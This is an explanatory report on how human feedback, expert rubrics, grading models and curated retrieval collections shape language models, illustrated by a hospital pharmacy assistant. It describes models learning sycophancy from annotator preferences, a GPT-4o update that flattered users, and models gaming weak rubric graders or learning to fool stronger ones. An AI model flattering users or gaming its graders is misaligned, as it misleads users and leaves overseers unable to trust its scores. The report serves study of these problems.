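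The contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group, who had produced no training data and taken no screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. Two people choosing at random between two answers would agree half the time.

In the best-known result, contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion and none of this training. When OpenAI gave the larger model the same training, contractors preferred it to the original GPT-3 85% of the time. A modest amount of human input therefore improved users' satisfaction more than a hundredfold increase in size. The smaller model had learned from both the sample answers and the rankings, so the result can't be credited to either alone.

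The study is strong evidence that human input can make a model more useful, but it provides little evidence that RLHF can teach a model a subject such as pharmacy. More than half of the tasks involved writing text or brainstorming, and only about one in eight was an open factual question. The researchers generally told contractors to skip anything they lacked the expertise to judge. InstructGPT made up information about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%) on tasks where the answer had to come from the text supplied, but those tasks tested whether a model stuck to its source. On some public tests of reading comprehension and translation, RLHF initially made the models worse, and the researchers had to mix general text back into training to limit the damage.

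### What annotators miss

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) divides the method's problems into those that better practice could solve and those that would require a different method or additional safeguards. It puts people's inability to judge difficult work in the second group. In one experiment it cites, people checking a model's summaries missed over half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time.

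Annotators without training in a field can also misjudge answers in a consistent direction. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) had three communication experts and a group of crowd workers rate 200 conversations in which one person described a personal problem and another offered support. The crowd workers gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of 21 questions. In one set of conversations, for 48% of the replies that the experts considered dismissive, at least one crowd worker thought the reply validated the person's feelings or showed understanding. The experts never disagreed with each other in this way.

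However, the experts weren't necessarily better judges of what helps. On six questions, the people who had sought support gave ratings closer to the crowd's than to the experts'. Kumar and colleagues suspect that both groups were just being polite.

Annotators who can't check an answer's content may judge it by how confident it sounds. Casper and colleagues warn that models trained with RLHF can sound confident when they are wrong, and that people reward them for it. Models can also learn to hedge, as InstructGPT did after OpenAI told its contractors to reward humility. When asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. In both cases, annotators can't see whether the model is accurate, so it learns a tone they can recognize instead.

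A comparison also leaves out how much better one answer is. Casper and colleagues give an example in which one kind of answer is always worth 1 point to the evaluator. Another kind is worth 10, but evaluators recognise its value only 40% of the time and otherwise think it worthless. The second kind averages 4 points even by the evaluators' own imperfect scores, yet it loses most comparisons. In pharmacy, an answer that warns of a rare but fatal interaction could easily lose to a shorter one in the same way.

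### Flattery of the user

Researchers call a model sycophantic if it tends to agree with users even when they are wrong. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explained how annotators' choices can lead to this behaviour. If annotators tend to prefer agreement to correction, the reward model gives agreement a higher reward. Even light training with this reward model then makes agreement more frequent. The effect is largest when the starting model is about equally likely to agree with the user or correct them, and almost disappears when it already corrects them nearly every time.

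To see how common such rewards are, the researchers took factual questions and added a user's mistaken suggestion or an unfounded challenge such as "Are you sure?" For each question, they generated 64 answers that went along with the user and 64 that stuck to the facts, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the answers that went along with the user scored higher on average. They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made the winner go along with the user more often on the questions where agreeing had scored higher, and made it more truthful on the rest.

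OpenAI had run into the problem in ChatGPT a year earlier. On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. It began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the behaviour partly to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the main reward that kept flattery in check. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Some of its expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but users in a trial liked it, and OpenAI went ahead. Since OpenAI changed several things at once, the episode doesn't show how much the ratings alone contributed.

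Shapira and colleagues suggest that flattery should be worst when the person who asked the question also judges the answer, because people who share a misconception will favour answers that repeat it. They haven't tested this, but it is a good reason for the hospital to be careful with thumbs-up ratings from nurses. A pharmacist who didn't ask the question has less reason to favour an answer that agrees with the nurse.

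### Over-optimisation

A reward model only approximates what people would choose, and training tends to exploit its errors. Suppose the reward model mistakenly scores a bad answer 0.3 above a good one, and the starting model gives each half the time. The exact solution gives the bad answer 65% of the time with a penalty weight of 0.5, and 99.8% of the time with a weight of 0.05. Casper and colleagues note that language models trained without any penalty often end up producing nonsense that scores well.

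The penalty limits both the damage and what the model learns from correct rewards. Checking the result is also difficult, because developers often test a model by asking people which answers they prefer. If annotators overlooked an error during training, similar annotators will probably overlook it in the test. The pharmacy's 200 questions are useful here only if somebody marks the answers against a reference such as the formulary, instead of just asking colleagues which they prefer.

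### Disagreement between experts

Experts still disagree with one another. Kumar and colleagues measured agreement among three communication experts with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha ranged from 0.29 to 0.78 depending on the question, with a median of 0.55. The experts agreed well on whether the supporter had asked about the other person's experiences, which is visible in the text, and much less on whether a reply communicated understanding. These figures are probably low, since the experts had little or no joint training. The study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in February 2026, according to Northwestern University's *Northwestern study finds LLMs are generally reliable for judging empathic communications* (2026).

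*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) found that psychiatrists disagreed about the quality of AI answers even after training together. Three psychiatrists spent 90 minutes agreeing on how to use the rating scales, then each rated the same 360 AI answers to invented mental health messages. Inter-rater reliability ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across eight qualities, and researchers usually regard anything below 0.40 as poor. Answers about suicide and self-harm, where a mistake matters most, had some of the highest disagreement.

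The follow-up interviews help explain why. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the answers 2 out of 5 for making the AI's limits clear, because almost none said outright that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the answer didn't pose as therapy and suggested professional help. When the second psychiatrist gave a 4, the first nearly always gave a 2, and averaging those scores gives a 3, which reflects neither psychiatrist's judgment.

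RLHF treats such a split as noise. Casper and colleagues report agreement rates of 63–77% in three well-known projects and conclude that when preferences differ, "the majority wins". In the missed tablet example, three of the eleven pharmacists would rather call the prescriber, but with a penalty weight of 0.5 the trained model recommends calling only 12% of the time. That is fine if the three were careless, but if they had a particular group of patients in mind, the model has lost important information. The reward model cannot tell these cases apart.

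### How far better annotators and aggregation help

Experts do remove some of these faults. In Kumar and colleagues' study, averaging the crowd workers' ratings did not make up for their lack of knowledge of the field, as the average still agreed less well with the experts than the experts did with each other. Another group of workers received an hour's training and still did not reach the experts' level.

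A few expert judgements can also do much to reduce flattery. In Shapira and colleagues' analysis, the reward model's preference depends on the average log-odds of annotators choosing agreement over correction. If annotators favour the flattering answer 60 to 40 in nine pairs out of ten but reject it 99 to 1 in the tenth, the average is slightly negative and the reward model favours correction. Shapira and colleagues also propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false claim, though this requires a reliable way to detect such agreement.

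Narrower questions also help experts agree. For *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026), two psychiatrists judged whether each of 1,048 cases contained enough information for a diagnosis, and they agreed on 90.4%. Some of that agreement would have occurred by chance, because most cases contained enough. Even so, the result is much better than what Jafari and colleagues got by asking for ratings of empathy or potential harm.

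Combining several experts' ratings makes the result more reliable. Averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings raised overall reliability from 0.27 to 0.53. *PSI-Bench* (2026) tests software that simulates patients with depression. Mental health professionals agreed only moderately with each other (0.43–0.57 on a scale like Krippendorff's), but the test's automatic rankings closely matched their majority choice (0.82). Casper and colleagues also point to methods that model each evaluator separately or account for expertise, so that a specialist in newborns could count for more on questions about newborns.

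None of this settles a disagreement of principle. More psychiatrists would give a more precise average of two incompatible standards. It would make sense for the pharmacy to separate questions of fact from questions of policy. If pharmacists disagree about a maximum dose, someone should look it up and correct the comparison. If they disagree about when a nurse should call the prescriber, the department has to decide, and it can write the decision into a rubric instead of leaving it to an unnoticed vote among the pharmacists.

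### What to record about comparisons

As with sample answers, the hospital should record each annotator's specialty. For comparisons, it should also record whether the annotator asked the question themselves and which questions they skipped. If it uses a public data set, it should name the set and state what it doesn't know about the annotators.

Documentation should include informal instructions too. OpenAI's researchers changed their written instructions during the project and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. They also told contractors to prioritize helpfulness when labelling the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. Someone who read only the evaluation instructions would misunderstand what the model had learned to do.

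Measuring agreement requires some planning, because at least two people have to judge the same pair. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons were each labelled by only one contractor because of cost. Jafari and colleagues cite a review that found that most major RLHF papers report no agreement statistics, and Casper and colleagues want companies to disclose details of how they collect feedback. An agreement rate for each topic, reported with the rate expected by chance, is more useful than an overall rate.

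Finally, the record should explain what happened to ties and disputes. OpenAI encouraged contractors to mark answers of similar quality as tied, then dropped those judgements before training the reward model. For the missed tablet, the hospital should keep all eleven votes, the three dissenters' reasons, and the name of whoever decided which answer the assistant should learn.

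## Expert rubrics and written principles as standards for grading

When a pharmacist chooses between two answers, the developer learns only about those two. If the pharmacist instead writes down what a good answer must contain, a grading model (a language model that marks other models' answers) can apply those criteria to as many answers as training produces. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used about 20,000 medical questions, with 16 answers to each and an average of 7.5 criteria per question. Marking every answer once against each of its criteria would take about 2.4 million judgements, far more than a team of doctors could make.

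Criteria are also easier to inspect than reward models. Gunjal and colleagues warn that reward models trained on comparisons often rely on superficial features such as length, which nobody can see by looking at the model's parameters. Anyone in the pharmacy can read a written criterion and object to it.

### How a rubric produces a score

Suppose a nurse asks whether a patient who takes warfarin, which prevents blood clots, can have ibuprofen for back pain. A pharmacist writes three criteria:

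| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Warns that ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding in a patient on warfarin | +5 |
| Suggests paracetamol, or tells the nurse to ask the prescriber about pain relief | +3 |
| Recommends another medicine that raises the risk of bleeding | −4 |

The assistant answers: "No. Ibuprofen with warfarin can cause serious bleeding. Give naproxen instead." The grading model receives the question, the answer and the rubric, and decides whether the answer meets each criterion. The warning earns 5 points. Naproxen is a close relative of ibuprofen with the same danger, so recommending it costs 4. HealthBench, a widely used medical test, divides the total by the highest total an answer could earn:

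(5 − 4) / (5 + 3) = 1/8 = 0.125

The pharmacy averages the scores for all its questions to get a test result. In training, the developer uses the score in place of the reward model's output.

The point values are a professional judgement, and this pharmacist has probably set them wrong. A reply of "I can't answer that" would score 0, which is less than the score for the naproxen answer, even though that advice could cause a serious bleed. With a penalty of 6 points, the naproxen answer would score −0.125 and rank below the refusal.

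A rubric score also depends on the formula, so anyone who reports one should say how they calculated it. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give credit for avoiding a fault and divide by the sum of all the points, ignoring minus signs. That method gives the naproxen answer 5/12, or 0.42, and the refusal 4/12, or 0.33.

Gunjal and colleagues recommend criteria that a grader can apply without specialist knowledge. The third criterion would be better if it listed the medicines that raise the risk of bleeding, because the grader now has to know them. Criteria should also not overlap, or an answer will gain or lose points twice for the same thing. *Eye of Judgement* (Martynov, Mordasheva and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of Russian-language models for which panels of specialists wrote 2,100 tasks and helped to develop 66 criteria.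 Five of the researchers compared 22 general criteria in pairs and merged the ones that overlapped, which left 13.

### HealthBench

OpenAI released HealthBench in 2025. It contains 5,000 health conversations, and 262 physicians across 60 countries helped develop it, according to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). The physicians wrote about 48,000 criteria, most of them specific to one conversation. HealthBench Hard is a subset of 1,000 difficult conversations, and HealthBench Consensus is a version that uses only 34 criteria, each validated by more than one physician.

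Grading models seem to agree with doctors about as well as doctors agree with each other. Mahmoud and colleagues compared three leading models with human experts in medicine and science, criterion by criterion. The models scored 79 to 81 out of 100 on a measure that weights met and unmet criteria equally, so a grader can't score well by marking every criterion as met. These scores are within the range reported for human graders on HealthBench and a similar test. On MedHELM, another medical test, *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models* (2026) reports a reliability of 0.47 between a group of grading models and clinicians, and 0.43 between clinicians. Both figures are low, so a grader can match the clinicians and still be inaccurate.

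In August 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) gave these scores out of 100:

| Test | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 49.6 | 51.4 | 55.0 |
| HealthBench Hard | 20.2 | 22.9 | 31.4 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 94.6 | 94.7 | 95.5 |
| HealthBench Professional (questions from clinicians) | 32.9 | 38.4 | 54.0 |

OpenAI adjusts these scores for length because a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion. On HealthBench Professional, the adjustment subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. GPT-5.6 Sol's answers averaged 2,894 characters, which reduced its score from 56.6 to 54.0. On the main test its answers were short, and the adjustment raised its score from 52.1 to 55.0. Older results don't include the adjustment, so the earlier score of 59.8 that OpenAI reported for o3 doesn't show that GPT-5.6 Sol is worse. Test settings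 can also distort scores. OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's HealthBench scores 19 days after publication because it had misconfigured the test, according to the change log in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

HealthBench has become less useful for comparing models. *InclusionMed* (2026), a collection of medical tests, ran it on eight current models of very different sizes and found their scores too close to tell them apart (a standard deviation of 4 points or less). The collection dropped HealthBench and kept HealthBench Professional.

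Results by category are more informative for a pharmacy. On HealthBench Professional, GPT-6 Astra scored 82.0 for communicating with patients but only 56.3 for medical calculation. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 69.8 and 48.4, and Gemini 4 Argon scored 64.4 and 54.0. The calculation scores are rough because there were at most 34 calculation tasks, but an assistant that answers questions about doses needs this skill.

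### Rubrics as training rewards

Gunjal and colleagues tested whether rubrics make good rewards as well as good tests. In one experiment they trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, in several ways on 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested it on 1,000 others:

| What guided the training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on expert answers, with no grading | 20.4% |
| A grading model's rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
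| The same rating, with a reference answer to compare against | 31.7% |
| Rubrics that a model wrote without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Rubrics that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubrics that a model wrote from reference answers | 35.9% |

A rubric or a reference answer alone added about 8 points to a plain rating, and the two together added 12. The physicians' rubrics did no better than those a model derived from reference answers. This suggests that experts can contribute nearly as much by approving one good answer as by writing a list of criteria, though the 1.1-point difference is too small to rank the two methods.

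The points mattered less than one might expect, since in every rubric version in the table the grading model read the rubric and gave a single overall mark without adding up points. In a related experiment, removing the negative criteria made no difference (37.2% either way). The researchers suspect that the model-written negative criteria missed the mistakes that actually occur, because predicting those mistakes takes experience.

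Mahmoud and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, then asked whether higher rubric scores meant better answers. They trained models with either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, which Gunjal and colleagues had used, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. They used three leading models from different companies, none involved in the training, as a reference.

The weak grader wrongly credited 10.3% of medical criteria and wrongly rejected 6.8%, and the model learned to exploit these errors during training. At the first check, all three reference models rejected 39% of the criteria that the weak grader had newly credited, and by the end they rejected 65%. The model's HealthBench score peaked partway through training and then lost a quarter of its gain. With the stronger grader, the share of rejected credits stayed between 15% and 21%, and the HealthBench score kept rising.

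The graders' mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. They gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, they credited points the answer implied but never stated, and they accepted the right general topic in place of the specific claim. In the warfarin example, a weak grader might accept "be careful about bleeding" as a warning about ibuprofen.

A better grader doesn't make up for a poor rubric. After a model was trained with GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, the reference models chose its answers over the original model's on 85.8% of medical questions when they used the rubric. Without the rubric, they chose the original model's answers on 78.4%. They rated the trained model's answers as more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. This is probably because 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and only 8.6% went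 to checking that claims were true or that faults were absent. Models had written these rubrics, but the physicians' criteria in HealthBench have a similar imbalance (76.1% to 22.5%).

No doctors took part in that comparison, and they might have valued the extra completeness more. Mahmoud and colleagues leave the obvious remedy, adding negative criteria, to future work, and Gunjal and colleagues saw no benefit from negative criteria written by a model. The pharmacy could try basing negative criteria on errors its pharmacists have seen, then have someone read a sample of answers without the rubric.

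Developers can also improve the grading. A single grading model is sensitive to the order and length of answers and may give a different mark on a second run, so *Judging the Judges* (2026) proposes using a group of graders as the reward. Even strong graders can fail on hard cases. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of grading errors, reports that 18 graders scored between 56% and 85% accuracy on the harder half of disputed criteria, where guessing would score 50%. In one study it covers, graders that reasoned before marking were harder to fool, but the trained model learned to write answers that fooled the stronger grader used to check the results.

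### General written principles

A rubric usually covers one question, whereas a general principle can apply to any answer. *Constitutional AI* (2022), which Mahmoud and colleagues describe as a forerunner of rubric rewards, introduced the use of general principles. Anthropic's researchers wrote 16 short principles about avoiding harm. A model criticised and rewrote its own answers using these principles, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the revised answers. The model then used the principles to compare pairs of answers, and the researchers trained a reward model on its choices. This second step is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback.

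Sixteen principles replaced human labels for more than 180,000 comparisons about harm. People still made the comparisons about helpfulness.

Anthropic published a much longer constitution, written mainly by Amanda Askell, in January 2026. Most of it explains the reasons for the behaviour the company wants, so that the model can apply those reasons to situations the authors did not foresee. Anthropic's Claude models use the constitution to write training conversations and rank possible answers.

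OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which also sets out whose instructions take priority when they conflict. To apply its principles on teenagers, for example, OpenAI first turns them into specific rules in its safety policies, on subjects such as eating disorders and emotional reliance. It then trains the model with additional safety data and tests whether the answers comply.

These documents contain very little pharmaceutical knowledge. A model can't learn that naproxen is dangerous with warfarin from a principle about being honest when uncertain, so it has to know that already or get it from somewhere else. The principles contain a few people's judgement about how to use such knowledge, and that judgement is applied to every answer. A count of labels would miss this, so an organisation should keep the text itself, with its version, its authors and the names of any specialists who advised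 them.

### Automatic checks

In some fields, a program can do the grading. Gunjal and colleagues treat this as the simplest kind of rubric, with one criterion that is either met or not. In programming, a unit test runs the model's code on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected result. In mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean checks that every step follows from the rules of logic and what has already been proved.

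Here people supply only the check, so a model can find a solution that none of them knew. Their knowledge goes into choosing the tests or stating the theorem formally. Code can pass every test and still fail on a case that nobody thought of, and a correct proof is of little use if the formal statement doesn't match what the mathematician meant.

An automatic check that accepts the result of a standard dose formula can reward bad advice, as an example from Gunjal and colleagues' training data shows. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg man with severe acidosis (too much acid in the blood) in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer is only about 150, because correcting the acidosis too quickly is dangerous. The rubric gives 5 points for using the formula, 5 for recommending 150, and 4 for explaining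 why the first dose should be smaller.

Many newer tests therefore combine the two methods. In PhysicianBench, one of the tests in *InclusionMed*, a model works through 100 cases in a simulated patient record system. A program checks whether it made the right changes to the record, while rubrics cover its reasoning and notes. The model succeeds in a case only if it passes every check. Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 62% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 46%.

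### When training and testing share authors, rubrics or graders

If the pharmacist who wrote the warfarin rubric lists the medicines that raise the risk of bleeding but forgets aspirin, training may teach the assistant to suggest aspirin. If the pharmacy also uses that rubric to mark its 200 test questions, answers that suggest aspirin get full marks.

Grading a system by the same standard it was given is sometimes appropriate. A hospital wants its assistant to follow the hospital's own rules, and a test based on those rules shows whether it does. But the test can't show that the rules are right or that pharmacists elsewhere would agree with them.

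OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a network of more than 260 physicians who "help us define, measure, and improve" ChatGPT's health answers. They have reviewed over 700,000 responses, and their feedback becomes rubrics. Rising scores on tests from the same network are good evidence that the models increasingly meet these physicians' standard, but weaker evidence that other doctors would be satisfied.

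In Gunjal and colleagues' experiment, training and testing overlapped because both used HealthBench questions and both used GPT-4o-mini to grade the answers. Their results on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test with fixed answers, are more independent. The relative gain over a plain rating was up to 7% on that test, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench.

A grading model may also favour models from its own family. In *InclusionMed*, OpenAI models graded both tests of reasoning, and two OpenAI models scored highest on them, GPT-6 Astra with 58.7 and GPT-6.1 Sol with 58.3. On the three tests that involve carrying out tasks, where programs do more of the grading, the same two models came eighth and ninth of 22. They may be better at reasoning than at using tools, but a second grader from another company would help show whether the first grader favoured them.

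Keeping some material out of training reduces the problem. When OpenAI tested whether hostile prompts could get past GPT-6 Astra's safety training, half of the prompts in its fixed test came from an attacker model that had produced no training data. The pharmacy could ask pharmacists at another hospital to write the marking criteria for its 200 questions, and use a different company's model to apply them. It should record who wrote each set of criteria, and which models and versions did the grading.

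### Models in place of expert annotators

A model that applies an expert's criteria still depends on the expert. Some developers hope to have models make the expert judgements themselves.

The August 2025 study *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* gave six models the same written guidelines that experts had used to label 200 items from each of five data sets. Four of the models averaged between 64% and 69% agreement with the experts' labels. Their agreement ranged from 43–47% on one legal data set to 84–87% on another. Asking these four models to reason step by step lowered their average accuracy slightly. Letting three models discuss their answers helped, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet rarely changed its answers, even when they were wrong.

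Developers have since replaced all of these models with much stronger ones. The comparison was also strict because it used labels the experts had agreed on as a group, and a single expert would probably have missed some of them too.

More recent work suggests dividing the labour between models and experts. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied the labelling of teaching strategies in tutoring transcripts. Two experts had spent six months revising a codebook, a set of definitions and rules for applying labels. The researchers had six models label 6,595 utterances using its earliest version. Experts then labelled cases on which the models strongly disagreed and explained their reasons, and a model used the explanations to rewrite the codebook.

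With the rewritten codebook, models matched the experts' labels 64.9% of the time, compared with 57.8% for the version that had taken six months. When experts answered a model's questions about the disagreements instead, the best result was 60.5%. Two automatic methods that used no expert input made the codebook worse. Models were therefore useful for finding the difficult cases and turning experts' reasons into clear rules, but they couldn't supply the reasons.

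Writing answers may be easier to hand over to AI than setting standards. OpenAI asked physicians to answer representative health questions with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel of physicians rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers higher than the physicians' on every criterion, including accuracy. If that result holds for pharmacy, the hospital's pharmacists should spend less time writing sample answers and more time on disputed cases. They could have several models grade the assistant's answers, then settle any disagreements themselves and record their reasons. They should also check a random sample of the grades the models agree on, in case the models share a mistake.

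## Retrieval from documents that people select and maintain

Sample answers, comparisons and rubrics change the pharmacy assistant through training. With retrieval, a pharmacist can correct a dose in the hospital's protocol, and the assistant can use the new figure without retraining as soon as the software has indexed it.

### From a document to an answer

People make decisions at every step, including the ones that look purely technical:

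| Step | What the software does | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting | Loads documents into the retrieval collection | Which documents to include, and who may add or remove them |
| Splitting and indexing | Cuts documents into passages and stores them in searchable form | How long a passage should be, where to cut, and which labels to attach, such as date or version |
| Searching | Compares the question with the stored passages | Whether to match words, meaning or both |
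| Ranking | Puts the most relevant passages first | How many to keep, and whether some sources outrank others |
| Answering | Gives the model the passages and the question | Whether the model may add what it learned in training, and what it should do if the search finds nothing useful |
| Citing | Links statements in the answer to passages | Which statements need a source, and who checks that the source supports them |

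Suppose a nurse asks for the treatment dose of enoxaparin, a drug for blood clots, for a patient with severely reduced kidney function. One paragraph of the protocol says to give the dose twice a day, and the next says to give it only once a day to patients like this one. If the software splits the document between these paragraphs, the search may return only the first, and the assistant will recommend double the correct daily amount. A programmer who sets a fixed passage length probably won't notice that the paragraphs belong together, as a pharmacist would.

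Labels matter when the right answer depends on who is asking. *Deploying Large Language Models with Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Prabhune and Berndt, 2024) describes a pilot at an IT company whose customers ran different versions of its products. A passage can then be right for one customer and wrong for another. Hospitals have the same problem when protocols differ for adults and children.

The two main ways to search are word matching and search by meaning. Word matching looks for the terms in the question, which suits drug names. Search by meaning turns the question and every passage into lists of numbers, called vectors, and picks the passages whose vectors best match the question's, so "blood thinner" can lead to a passage about enoxaparin. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020), the paper that gave RAG its name, compared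 the two methods on 21 million 100-word passages from Wikipedia. On one set of factual questions, the paper's system got 44.0% right with search by meaning and 31.8% with word matching. Word matching did better at checking factual claims, perhaps because those claims mostly concerned named people and things. The pharmacy should try both methods on its own questions.

### The probability of an answer

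Lewis and colleagues wrote the probability of an answer y to a question x as a sum over the passages z that the search returns:

p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

Here p(z | x) is the probability of retrieving passage z for question x, and p(y | x, z) is the probability that the model gives answer y after reading that passage.

Suppose the collection contains the current enoxaparin protocol and an old one that doesn't mention kidney function. The search gives the current protocol a probability of 0.7 and the old one 0.3. The model gives the right dose with probability 0.9 after reading the current protocol, but only 0.1 after reading the old one. The probability of a right answer is

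0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66

If a pharmacist removes the old protocol, the probability rises to 0.9.

Many current systems put all the passages into one long text for the model and never calculate this sum. The formula is still useful because it separates finding the right passage from using it, and people can improve either one.

Lewis and colleagues also showed how strongly answers can depend on the collection. They listed 82 positions, such as president of Peru, whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018, and asked the same model about them using Wikipedia from each date. The model named the right person about 70% of the time when the Wikipedia version matched the year in question. Accuracy fell to 12% for 2016 leaders with the 2018 version, and to 4% for 2018 leaders with the 2016 version.

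### Retrieval alone in the pharmacy assistant

Suppose the hospital runs its assistant with retrieval but without business rules, filters or further training of its own, and the assistant answers all 200 test questions. The search finds the right passage for 80% of them. The assistant answers 80% of those questions correctly. When the search misses the passage, the model has only its general training and whatever else the search returned, and it answers 30% correctly. Overall accuracy is

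0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.70

The pharmacists then improve the collection. They add missing protocols, rewrite unclear headings and remove duplicates, and the search now finds the right passage 90% of the time:

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75

| Collection | Passage found | Correct when found | Correct when not found | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 160 questions | 128 | 12 | 140 of 200 (70%) |
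| Improved | 180 questions | 144 | 6 | 150 of 200 (75%) |

The assistant answers ten more questions correctly with the same model. A reader who saw only the two scores might credit the model's developer with the improvement.

Each percentage point of passages found adds half a point of accuracy, because the assistant's accuracy is 50 points higher with the right passage than without it. Even a perfect search would raise accuracy only to 80%. To exceed that, the hospital would need clearer passages or a model that uses them better. The calculation assumes that the assistant handles the newly found passages as well as the others, which may be optimistic if they cover harder topics.

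The improvement would mean much less if the pharmacists had looked at the test questions before choosing what to add. The *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark* reports that retrieval raised the accuracy of Google's Gemini 2.5 from 52.15% to 65.57% on 488 of its questions, but warns that its developers knew the test's content and could choose documents to suit it. The pharmacists should therefore choose documents based on the log of calls from the wards, without reading the 200 test questions.

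### What better documents have achieved

Companies that have tried retrieval report that preparing the documents is much of the work. In *Toward a knowledge management method for training customer support AI agents*, Dzenuska and Rudzajs surveyed customer support leaders at 20 software companies that had introduced or were introducing AI agents. Three-quarters had difficulty giving the agent knowledge of their products and services. To fix poor answers, 90% rewrote their help articles and 80% restructured them.

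The researchers then tested rewriting at a European software company. Its knowledge manager revised ten help articles to meet written requirements, such as that each article should cover one problem and every paragraph should make sense on its own. The manager also wrote two questions about each article, with ideal answers. The same model, GPT-4 Turbo, answered the 20 questions twice, once using the original articles and once using the revised ones.

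On average, human ratings rose by 0.9 points for truthfulness and 1.25 for usability. Similarity in meaning to the ideal answers rose from 0.42 to 0.62, where 1 is a perfect match. But rewriting can also remove knowledge. Two answers got worse on every measure because the headings in a revised article no longer pointed to the right instructions and the article lacked information that the ideal answer contained.

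This evidence is encouraging but weak. The test was small, and the person who revised the articles also decided what counted as an ideal answer, so some of the gain may reflect that person's wording.

Hospital pharmacists have had larger gains from a similar system. In *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, pharmacists reviewed prescriptions with and without help from a 14-billion-parameter model connected to a structured drug knowledge base. With help, their accuracy rose from 82.6% to 97.2%, the share of problem prescriptions they caught rose from 55% to 98%, and they took about half as long. Because the comparison was with no AI, the study does not show how much of the gain came from the knowledge base.

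Experts also have to maintain the collection after launch. Medical experts do this for CataractBot, which serves cataract patients in India, and ASHABot, which serves community health workers there. In *Designing Culturally Aligned AI Systems For Social Good in Non-Western Contexts*, Dennison, Jain and colleagues (2026) studied these and six other systems and interviewed 17 of the developers and domain experts behind them. They concluded that human resources mattered more for safe and effective results than technical expertise alone. Because the interviewees had worked on the systems, and two of the researchers had helped develop three of the systems, the study is better evidence of how much work people did than of how much that work improved the answers.

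### Commercial legal research tools

Legal publishers have some of the most carefully maintained collections, and several promised that retrieval would prevent or nearly eliminate hallucinations. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested three of these publishers' products between March and May 2024. The researchers, most of them at Stanford University, wrote or collected 202 legal questions and registered them publicly before the test, so that they couldn't choose questions based on the results.

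They counted a response as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it. A response was incomplete if the tool refused to answer or gave no source for its main claims. They also looked for the causes of each hallucination, and some had more than one:

| | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Share of all questions** | | | |
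| Accurate, with valid sources | 65% | 42% | 19% |
| Incomplete | 18% | 25% | 62% |
| Hallucinated | about 1 in 6 | about 1 in 3 | about 1 in 6 |
| **Share of hallucinated responses** | | | |
| Search missed the best sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Source did not apply to the question | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Model reasoned wrongly | 28% | 61% | 49% |

All three hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without retrieval. Ask Practical Law AI searched only articles that more than 650 lawyers had written or edited for the publisher, not the court decisions and statutes themselves. This restriction probably explains why it failed to give a complete answer to most questions. When it did give one, it was wrong nearly as often as it was right, so expert-written documents didn't make its answers reliable.

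Better documents and search might have prevented many of Lexis+ AI's errors. Westlaw's tool often had relevant sources but misread them, so its errors call for a better model or a check on the answer instead.

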